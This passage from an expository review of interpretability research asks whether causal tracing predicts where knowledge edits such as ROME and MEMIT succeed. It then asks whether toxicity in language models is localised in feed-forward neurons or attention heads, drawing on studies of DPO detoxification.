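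Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the false answer was more likely than the true one in nearly 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the method to several layers and thousands of facts at once. The researchers used tracing to choose layers 3–8 of GPT-J, counting from 0. For each fact, MEMIT finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream after layer 8 at the subject's last token. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, the edit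 to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each layer contributes about equally. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row. Because MEMIT divides the change evenly by design, its success isn't evidence of how training distributed the original facts.

### Does a stronger trace predict a better edit?

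When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different depths of GPT-2 XL, the edits generalised best to rephrased prompts at the 18th layer, within the range that tracing had highlighted. But both results were averages over many facts, and two averages can peak at the same depth even if the trace for any given fact is unrelated to the best place to edit it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact by restoring feed-forward outputs, five layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success mainly by how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

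In GPT-J, a stronger tracing effect at a layer generally did not predict a more successful edit there. It should have if edits work best where the model stores a fact. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6 (counting from 1), ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits still succeeded.

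The researchers then measured how much of the variance in success each factor explained.

| Measure of success (ROME) | Choice of layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Rephrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from its failure there. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to predict. Success varied more on rephrased prompts, so those results are more informative, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points for them.

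Hase and colleagues also tried to make the editing task more like tracing. Using four editing methods, they erased facts, strengthened them, and forced the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's name. Across these combinations, tracing results added at most 3.2 points to the explained variance in edit success on the original prompt. The noisy-name task, which copies the conditions of tracing, gave the largest gain. Tracing results added almost nothing for erasing facts with ROME, where one might most expect the storage site to matter.

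The researchers looked separately at 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, in case tracing had seemed unhelpful only because facts are spread so widely that any edit hits part of the relevant memory. Tracing was no more useful for those facts.

### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit shows that changing a layer's weights can control the model's answer. It doesn't show that the layer stored the fact, because the original answer may have come from somewhere else. If successful edits did show where facts are stored, nearly every layer Hase and colleagues tested would store nearly every fact.

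Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in attention heads. When they edited 16 heads that probes had linked to truthfulness, the model became about as truthful as when they fine-tuned attention weights throughout the model. But optimised edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the first result is not strong evidence that the probed heads control truthfulness. Claims that successful edits show which feed-forward layers control a behaviour need the same comparison with random locations.

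Newer work suggests that the best place to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried a variant of ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. Using one fixed layer for all facts worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. Even on WikiBio, the dataset with the largest gaps, the fixed layer reached 83% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma, compared with 89% and 93% for individually chosen layers. Layers chosen by tracing reached 69% and 68%. The fixed layer had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers picked it using the test facts.

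Tracing can still help with editing. Meng and colleagues used it to identify the last token of the subject's name, where edits work better than at other tokens. It can also identify a suitable range of layers in some models. Park and Jo compared average tracing effects with average editing success across the layers of two masked diffusion models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with the strongest tracing effects. These are correlations between averages, so the high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

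### The traced layer can move

Where a model stores a fact shouldn't depend on how someone phrases a question, since the weights stay the same. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a tool for inspecting and editing models, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced differently worded prompts in GPT-2 XL.

| Subject | Start of prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
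| Eiffel Tower | "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| Eiffel Tower | "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| Space Needle | "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| Space Needle | "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |
| Space Needle | "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" | 14 |

These examples cover only six prompts about two landmarks. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no numbers, and they say the variability needs a proper study. The traced layers all fall within the same broad region of a 48-block model, so the examples give reason to doubt that tracing can identify a single layer, but not that it can identify a range of layers.

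Further training can also move the tracing peak. *Moir*, a 2026 paper on knowledge editing, reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, though the paper still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit. Instruction tuning seems unlikely to have moved the model's facts six layers up. It may have changed how the model uses them, or the curve may be so flat that a small change shifts its peak.

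### Do rules need edits at several depths?

A mathematical rule can appear as a formula, a description in words or a worked example. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics in all three forms. In one case, they changed the geometric mean from √(ab) to √(a + b), so that the mean of 16 and 9 became 5.

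In GPT-J, tracing effects peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13–15 for worked examples. The peak for worked examples also came later in two Qwen models and Llama 3 8B. Completing a worked example also takes arithmetic, which could account for the later peak, so the difference doesn't have to mean that the rule is stored in two places.

Wang and colleagues then split their edits to match, making one shared update for formulas and descriptions in early layers and another for examples in middle layers. In Qwen2-7B, this method scored 87.6% on "rule understanding", which measures consistency across the three forms, compared with 19.6% for MEMIT. But the MEMIT baseline edited only one form at a time. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, in which they edited all three forms in the same layers.

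| Edits to all three forms | Rule understanding, Qwen2-7B | New examples, Qwen2-7B | Rule understanding, Llama 3 8B | New examples, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layers, separate updates | 82.5% | 50.6% | 42.3% | 35.5% |
| Same layers, joint update | 84.3% | 51.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% |
| Divided between early and middle layers | 87.6% | 64.6% | 45.9% | 41.2% |

Most of the gain in rule understanding therefore came from editing all three forms, and dividing the edits by depth added only about three points. Dividing them added more when the model had to apply the rule to new numbers, about 13 points in Qwen2-7B and 4 in Llama 3. Some of these tests may be too easy. In the paper's demonstration, the new numbers are 12 and 13, for which the edited rule gives 5, the same answer as in the example used for the edit.

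The improvement doesn't show that tracing identified the right depths either. All three forms share a subject, so their keys are probably very similar, and a matrix can return only one output for a given key. Putting the edits in separate layers could reduce the conflict between them, whichever layers the researchers used. Reversing the assignment, with examples in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, would test whether the depths matter.

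### Why can edits work where tracing finds little?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere. Suppose layers 4–9 together add 5 to the score of "Spain", and an edit at layer 17 adds 12 to the score of "Sweden". The model then answers "Sweden", although the weights that raised the score of "Spain" are unchanged.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, although tracing pointed to layer 7. In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top token in the residual stream at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24, so the model didn't process the new answer the way it had processed the old one. This is a single case, and "Germany" may have appeared earlier just because ROME inserted an unusually strong vector.

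Redundancy is another possible explanation. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths through the blocks for most facts, and for about a third of prompts they could combine the early steps of one path with the later steps of another. If several layers can supply a fact, tracing may identify only some of them. But redundancy alone doesn't explain why editing one layer is enough, because the edit would also have to override the untouched copies, which should still push the model toward the old answer.

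Hochman and colleagues propose instead that recall takes several steps and that an edit works at any necessary step, whether or not that step retrieves the fact. This could explain why edits succeed in early and middle layers. It fits less well with the edits that Hase and colleagues made at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, because the main paths in Llama and Qwen usually ended in the first quarter of the model. GPT-J might have longer paths, but overriding seems the more natural explanation for such late edits. Hochman and colleagues made no edits, so their proposal is untested.

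An experimenter could compare the explanations by mapping the paths for each fact and then inserting a new answer into one feed-forward layer at a time. They would need to measure the smallest edit that changes the model's answer, because full-strength edits succeed in almost every layer.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Overriding | Edits at skipped blocks need be no larger than edits on the path |
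| Redundancy | A smaller edit to the main path is enough once the experimenter disables the alternative path |
| Any necessary step | Edits on the path can be much smaller than edits at skipped blocks |

More than one of these could be true, so the experimenter should also try removing the old fact without inserting a new one, by replacing a layer's output at the subject's name with its average output for many subjects. If the model still gives the old answer, but an edit at the same layer can change it, the edit is overriding information from elsewhere. The erasure test by Hase and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they optimised the edit to make the right answer less likely, and such an edit can suppress "Spain" at a layer that never supplied it.

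## Is toxicity located in particular feed-forward layers?

Editing one layer can change a model's answer even if the original answer came from elsewhere in the model. The same problem arises with toxicity, where it is harder to solve because toxic text can use thousands of different words, while a fact usually has one right answer. Researchers first reported small sets of "toxic neurons", mostly in the upper half of GPT-2. Later work on larger models found that such neurons account for only a small part of the change when training makes a model less toxic.

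### How researchers score toxicity

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, define toxic text as text likely to make people leave a discussion. In practice, researchers measure toxicity with a classifier, most commonly Google's Perspective API, which gives a text scores between 0 and 1 for general toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. To obtain text to score, they usually have a model continue sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Several studies use the dataset's "challenge" subset, about 1,200 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations.

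Some studies report the average of these scores, and others report the share of continuations that score above 0.5. Waldis and colleagues generate 25 continuations of each prompt and keep the highest score. If 24 of them score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.13 but the highest is 0.9. Different classifiers also score the same text differently, so scores are comparable only within a study.

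### Turning up polite neurons and turning down toxic ones

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used value vectors that promote concepts to make the 24-block GPT-2 less toxic. In under five minutes, they picked ten vectors by hand whose top tokens were words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". All ten were in layers 14–23. They then fixed the vectors' activations at 3, a high value. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten random vectors that Perspective rated non-toxic reduced toxicity by only 10%, so the polite content of the chosen vectors seems to matter.

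This experiment shows that changing only a few feed-forward neurons in the upper layers can make a model's output much less toxic. But it doesn't show which layers the toxicity comes from, because polite words can override toxic words promoted by any layer, just as an edited fact can override the original. The ten neurons also came from the upper layers partly because the search used vocabulary projection, which is most informative there.

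Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked instead for neurons that respond to toxic text. They treated each neuron as a classifier and recorded its highest value on each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences. From these values they calculated its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher value than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then multiplied the output of every neuron that did better than guessing by

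1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron that detects perfectly (an AUROC of 1) loses all its output, one with an AUROC of 0.75 loses half, and one with 0.52 loses 4%. In Mistral-7B, this dampening cut the toxicity score from 0.380 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. In GPT-2 XL, the score fell less, from 0.382 to 0.289.

Suau and colleagues call these neurons "experts", which suggests a small group, but the method adjusts every neuron that beats chance, even slightly. In MPT-7B, halving the output of the best detectors worked well with up to about 4,000 of them. Doing the same to random neurons left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons matters. The researchers considered all linear layers outside attention, at every depth, so the experiment tests feed-forward layers but doesn't tie toxicity to a particular part of the model. (Some of these "neurons" are probably dimensions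 of a feed-forward layer's final output and not hidden units.)

### What preference training changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made the best-known case for toxic neurons. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. For each pair, it minimises

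loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))])

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation, P₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to about 0.626 when β is 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by making polite text more likely, toxic text less likely, or both.

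Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Its average toxicity on the challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To explain this, they first looked for toxic neurons in the original model. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream after the last block, averaged over the tokens in a comment. The probe recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The examples they list are in blocks 12–19, counting from 0. One of the most toxic, neuron 770 in block 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash".

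Subtracting this neuron's value vector from the final residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305. Because this intervention changed the stream and not the neuron itself, it shows that the vector's direction matters for the output, but not how much the neuron contributes to the output.

DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons fired less because the residual stream entering their layers moved away from their key vectors. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier feed-forward layers.

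Most of these value vectors had changed in the opposite direction to the stream because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations instead of zero. Suppose training adds 0.01 to a value vector in a toxic direction, and the neuron's activation is −0.1. The neuron's contribution in that direction then changes by −0.001. If 5,000 neurons change in this way, the stream moves by −5 in that direction. The dot product between the stream and the key of a toxic neuron in a later layer might then fall from 4 to −1, which leaves that neuron almost inactive.

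So even in this account, the weight changes are spread over many layers, and only their target, the group of toxic neurons, is localised.

Lee and colleagues tested the account by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level of the original model, and perplexity didn't increase. Strengthening seven feed-forward neurons is enough to make the model toxic again. But this doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by turning these neurons down, because keys ten times as long can make them fire far more strongly than they did in the original model. If a key's dot product with the residual stream was 2 before DPO and 1 after it, the intervention raises it to 10. Like a strong factual edit, this could override DPO's other changes.

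### How much of the effect do toxic neurons explain?

Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of toxic neurons more directly. They applied the same kind of DPO training to GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In each original model, they then selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe and set their activations to the averages from the DPO-trained model. If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, this change should reproduce most of its effect.

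It didn't. In GPT-2, the toxicity score was 0.545 before training and 0.210 after it. (The starting score is higher than the 0.453 that Lee and colleagues reported because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify.) Changing the 256 neurons lowered the score to 0.465, so they reproduced

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%

of the reduction. In the other models, they reproduced less.

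| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| DPO-trained model | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of the reduction reproduced | 24% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

(The paper also gives a score of 0.221 for Mistral after DPO, which would raise the last figure to about 18%.)

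The researchers also tried a stricter definition, which required a toxic neuron to have a toxic word among its top ten tokens. Only 59 neurons qualified in GPT-2, 14 in Mistral, seven in Llama and three in Gemma. Changing these neurons reproduced about 20% of the reduction in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

The comparison between models is slightly biased against the localised account. The 256 neurons are about 0.26% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons but only 0.06% of Llama's, which could explain part of the difference in effect. This can't explain the whole difference, because Mistral has the same number of feed-forward neurons as Llama but showed an effect five times as large.

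The percentages are also approximate because the researchers replaced each activation with a constant, which removes the neuron's response to particular words. They tested only whether the changes to these neurons are sufficient to reduce toxicity. The opposite experiment would restore the neurons' original activations in the DPO-trained model and measure how much of the toxicity returns. The test with the enlarged keys is similar, but it doesn't hold the activations at their original level.

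### Half the neurons move each way

Yang and colleagues then asked where the rest of the reduction came from. For every feed-forward neuron, they multiplied its average activation by its value vector and measured how far the result pointed in the probe's direction, before and after DPO. This measure of toxicity fell for 52–58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose slightly for the others. The models became less toxic because the decreases outweighed the increases.

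The neurons that became less toxic fall into four groups, depending on whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. The example below uses value vectors with a component of 2 or −2 in the toxic direction.

| Value vector | Original activation | Example of a change in activation | Toxic contribution | Share of the four groups in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
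|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | 0.5 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | −0.05 to −0.10 | −0.1 to −0.2 | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | 0.5 to 0.6 | −1.0 to −1.2 | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | −0.10 to −0.05 | 0.2 to 0.1 | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues describe belong to the first row. Looking only for active neurons that promote swear words would miss the neurons in the other rows. An anti-toxic neuron can be hard to recognise from its top tokens, but reversing the sign of its value vector often brings swear words to the top. In GPT-2, most of the neurons in the table have negative activations because 87% of all its feed-forward neurons are negative on average. In the three larger models, about half are.

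When the researchers set all four groups to their post-DPO activations, the scores fell to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral. These drops ranged from about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama to 121% in GPT-2.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the experiment keeps all the helpful changes and discards the harmful ones, which should produce a large reduction. The four groups together contain every neuron that moved in the helpful direction, more than half of the feed-forward neurons in the model. Random changes to the activations would move about half of the neurons in the helpful direction, and keeping only those changes might also make the model less toxic. The researchers didn't test this. They found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's change and the toxicity of its value vector, and they describe the changes as largely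 random.

The groups' effects also don't simply add up. In Mistral, changing the whole first group, about 71,000 neurons, lowered the score only from 0.507 to 0.502, while changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.455. The 256 may include neurons from outside that group, but the result is a reason not to treat each set's effect as a fixed share of the total.

A separate experiment better supports the distributed account because it doesn't use the trained model's activations. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most similar to the probe, then lowered the activations of the toxic ones by 1% and raised those of the anti-toxic ones by 1%. (Lowering a negative activation moves it further from zero.) This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and slightly more in the other three models, with almost no change in perplexity. The generated text matched real Wikipedia continuations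 somewhat less well, scoring 0.196 in Llama compared with 0.225 originally.

So very small changes spread over half of the feed-forward neurons can do what DPO does. This doesn't prove that DPO works this way, but it is plausible because toxic neurons reproduce only a small share of DPO's effect. DPO also changes attention weights, and these experiments don't measure how much those changes contribute directly.

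### Why a last-layer probe favours late layers

In all four models, the feed-forward layers that reduced toxicity the most seemed to be near the output, and the first ten or so contributed very little. Yang and colleagues caution that this may be partly because they trained their probe on the residual stream after the last block. Lee and colleagues selected their toxic neurons with the same kind of probe.

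A probe can miss an early neuron's contribution to toxic output. For example, suppose a neuron in block 3 signals an insult by writing (1, 0), and a neuron in block 20 responds to that direction by writing (0, 1), which raises the scores of swear words. If the probe relies on the second coordinate, the block 3 neuron gets a toxicity score of 0, even though the block 20 neuron would not have fired without it. Late feed-forward layers also tend to write longer vectors, so the same percentage change in activation changes the probe's output more.

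A fairer comparison would be to train a separate probe at each depth, or to ablate the same number of neurons in each layer and score the text the model then generates.

Some toxic neurons are in the lower half of a model even when they are identified with a last-layer probe, the method that most favours the upper half. Of the GPT-2 neurons that Yang and colleagues list, one in block 6 and another in block 7 promote swear words. In Gemma, which has 26 blocks, two of the three neurons that met the stricter definition are in blocks 3 and 4. The one in block 4, which promotes "idiot" and "moron", is more similar to the probe than any other neuron in the model.

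### Toxicity is easiest to read in the lower layers

Waldis and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They studied more than 20 models and model versions, mostly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 22,000 prompts, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens at every depth. They then trained linear probes on these averages to predict the toxicity score of either the prompt or the model's output, and judged the probes by the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

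The average correlation for prompt toxicity across six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, peaked at 0.83 in the first third of the blocks and then declined. Two other measures, including one that subtracts a probe's performance on a control task, showed a similar pattern. The toxicity of the generated text was harder to decode, with a peak correlation of 0.72.

These probes take the residual stream as input, so they don't show that the lower feed-forward layers compute anything about toxicity. A swear word is often recognisable from its embedding, before any feed-forward layer has processed it, and averaging over all the tokens makes it available to the probe wherever it occurs. The correlation was about as strong at layer 1 as at layer 23, which suggests that much of the information is in the residual stream almost from the start.

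Waldis and colleagues also compared models and found that less toxic ones tended to encode the prompt's toxicity more strongly. This was particularly true in the vectors at the tokens the models generated, where the correlation between a model's toxicity and the strength of the encoding reached −0.89 for toxic prompts. The researchers conclude that models generate less toxic text when they have more information about the input's toxicity.

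However, the base models were nearly equally toxic, scoring from 0.58 to 0.63, while the instruction-tuned versions scored between 0.21 and 0.42. Most of the variation was therefore between base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning could produce the same correlation by lowering toxicity and strengthening the encoding for separate reasons.

The study's own results for DPO, however, indicate that a model can become less toxic while its encoding of toxicity gets weaker. Versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya 23 that other researchers had detoxified with DPO were much less toxic, but their residual streams contained less readable information about toxicity at all depths, especially in the upper layers. They also contained less information about the length of the prompt, so the loss isn't specific to toxicity.

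To test for causation, Waldis and colleagues skipped each of blocks 2 to 10 in turn in the base version of OLMo, because toxicity was most readable in those blocks. Skipping a block raised the toxicity of the output by 2.0 on average, apparently in percentage points, and skipping block 7 raised it by 6.2. They take this as evidence that information about toxicity helps the model avoid toxic output.

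The experiment does not establish that interpretation. Skipping a block also removes everything else that its attention and feed-forward layers contribute, and a damaged model might copy more words from a toxic prompt. Useful comparisons would have been skipping later blocks, where toxicity is less readable, and deleting only the directions that the probe relies on.

### Can early encoding and late writing both be true?

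The two conclusions about depth are compatible because Waldis and colleagues mostly measured whether a model's internal state contains information about a toxic prompt, while Lee and colleagues looked for neurons that make toxic words more likely.

In the prompt "Those idiots are so", the embedding of "idiots" may already contain a component that marks it as an insult. After attention carries this component to "so", a feed-forward neuron in a later block can respond to it by adding a vector that promotes "stupid". In this case, a probe can detect toxicity in the embedding, before the feed-forward layer that promotes a toxic next word.

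Several findings fit this account. The prompt's toxicity became readable more gradually in the vectors at generated tokens, where the correlation took six layers to exceed 0.60, as one would expect if attention has to bring the information there. When Lee and colleagues also applied vocabulary projection to GPT-2's residual stream on 295 prompts that led to one particular swear word, the largest rises in the word's probability all occurred at feed-forward layers. DPO made the late toxic neurons fire less by changing the stream that entered their layers, so their activity depends on what happens earlier.

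The evidence doesn't yet connect these steps in one model. The probing results come from models with about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, and none of these experiments follows the information from a toxic prompt to the neurons that promote a toxic reply. One could replace the early feed-forward outputs at "idiots" with those from a neutral word and check whether the late toxic neurons fire less. If they did, it would mean they depend on something the early layers contribute. Otherwise, the embedding and attention might be enough.

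Early and late layers aren't clearly divided either, since Gemma has toxic neurons in blocks 3 and 4. These neurons may respond to an insult in the prompt, promote one in the output, or both.

### Concentration in attention heads

Attention can also add toxic content directly. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, August 2026) searched for attention heads that do this in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used a lens, a trained form of vocabulary projection, to convert each head's output into 50 likely tokens, and counted the toxic words among them over 200 toxic prompts.

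In the 8B model, five heads produced about 35% of all the toxic words found, compared with about 10% for the top five heads in the 70B model. Setting the 15 most toxic heads to zero reduced the toxicity of the 8B model's output by 16.7%, while removing random heads slightly increased it. In the 70B model, removing the 15 most toxic heads worked no better than removing random ones. The researchers conclude that targeted ablation works only when the toxic signal is concentrated enough.

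The difference in concentration depends on whether one considers the number of heads or their proportion of the model's total. The 8B model has 1,024 heads and the 70B model has 5,120, so five heads are a much smaller proportion of the 70B model. The top five heads had about 70 times the share they would have under an even spread in the 8B model, and about 100 times in the 70B model. Removing 15 heads removes 1.5% of the 8B model's heads but only 0.3% of the 70B model's. Removing about 75 heads from the 70B model would have been a fairer test of whether its toxicity is less localised.

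The positive result for the 8B model is also fragile. Two other trained lenses identified the same head as the most toxic, but removing the 15 heads they selected changed toxicity by less than 1%. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran each of these evaluations once, and the 70B test used only 40 prompts.

In a further experiment, the researchers subtracted a toxic direction at six kinds of location, including the inputs and outputs of feed-forward layers, choosing the layers that looked most toxic through the lens. In the 8B model, feed-forward outputs looked the least toxic of the six, but changing them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. Feed-forward inputs looked very toxic, yet changing them made the model's output more toxic. Changing the inputs to attention layers worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in the 8B model.

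This is further evidence that looking for toxic words is a poor way to find the components that influence toxicity. But subtracting a direction from a layer's output can suppress toxicity that came from elsewhere, so we can't conclude from the 34% that toxicity is located in the feed-forward layers.

### Do insults, threats and profanity behave alike?

Most of these experiments use a single toxicity score, which combines different kinds of language. Waldis and colleagues compared the score of each prompt with the score of its most toxic word. For profanity and sexually explicit text, that word tended to score higher than the whole prompt. Insults, threats and attacks on a person's identity depended more on context. For example, "kill" can appear in a threat or in the phrase "kill time".

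The difference affects where probes detect the information. They detected sexually explicit content best in the lowest layers and attacks on identity best around layer 7. Threats were harder to detect than profanity at every depth. These results fit the broader finding that lower layers deal mostly with wording, though the probes again tested the residual stream and not the feed-forward layers. Skipping single blocks in OLMo raised profanity by up to 16.0 points but threats only slightly.

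Geva and colleagues reported separate results for several kinds of toxicity in their 2022 experiment with ten polite neurons. They compared this approach with a filter that stopped GPT-2 from generating any word on a list of banned words.

| Share of continuations that are toxic | Original GPT-2 | Ten polite neurons turned up | Banned words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 52.5% | 27.9% | 32.3% |
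| Sexually explicit | 34.1% | 20.4% | 21.9% |
| Attack on identity | 16.8% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| Threat | 16.4% | 6.0% | 16.3% |

The filter greatly reduced profanity but barely reduced threats, presumably because most threats use ordinary words. The polite neurons reduced threats by 63%, more than any other kind of toxicity. They may have changed the direction of the whole text, for example towards an apology, whereas the filter could only replace individual words.

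Methods that identify toxic neurons by their top tokens are likely to miss the same kinds of toxicity as the filter does. A neuron that promotes swear words is easy to recognise, but one that helps turn an ordinary sentence into a threat may promote only innocuous words such as "you" or "will". Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their word counts favour explicit language.

Even explicit words don't share a single toxic direction. Yang and colleagues split the value vectors of 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 into three main directions, corresponding roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity in at least one of these directions and away from it in another. After DPO, a similar share of neurons became less toxic in one direction and more toxic in another. The division of neurons into four groups therefore depends on using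 one overall probe, because a neuron that is toxic for swear words can be anti-toxic for insults.
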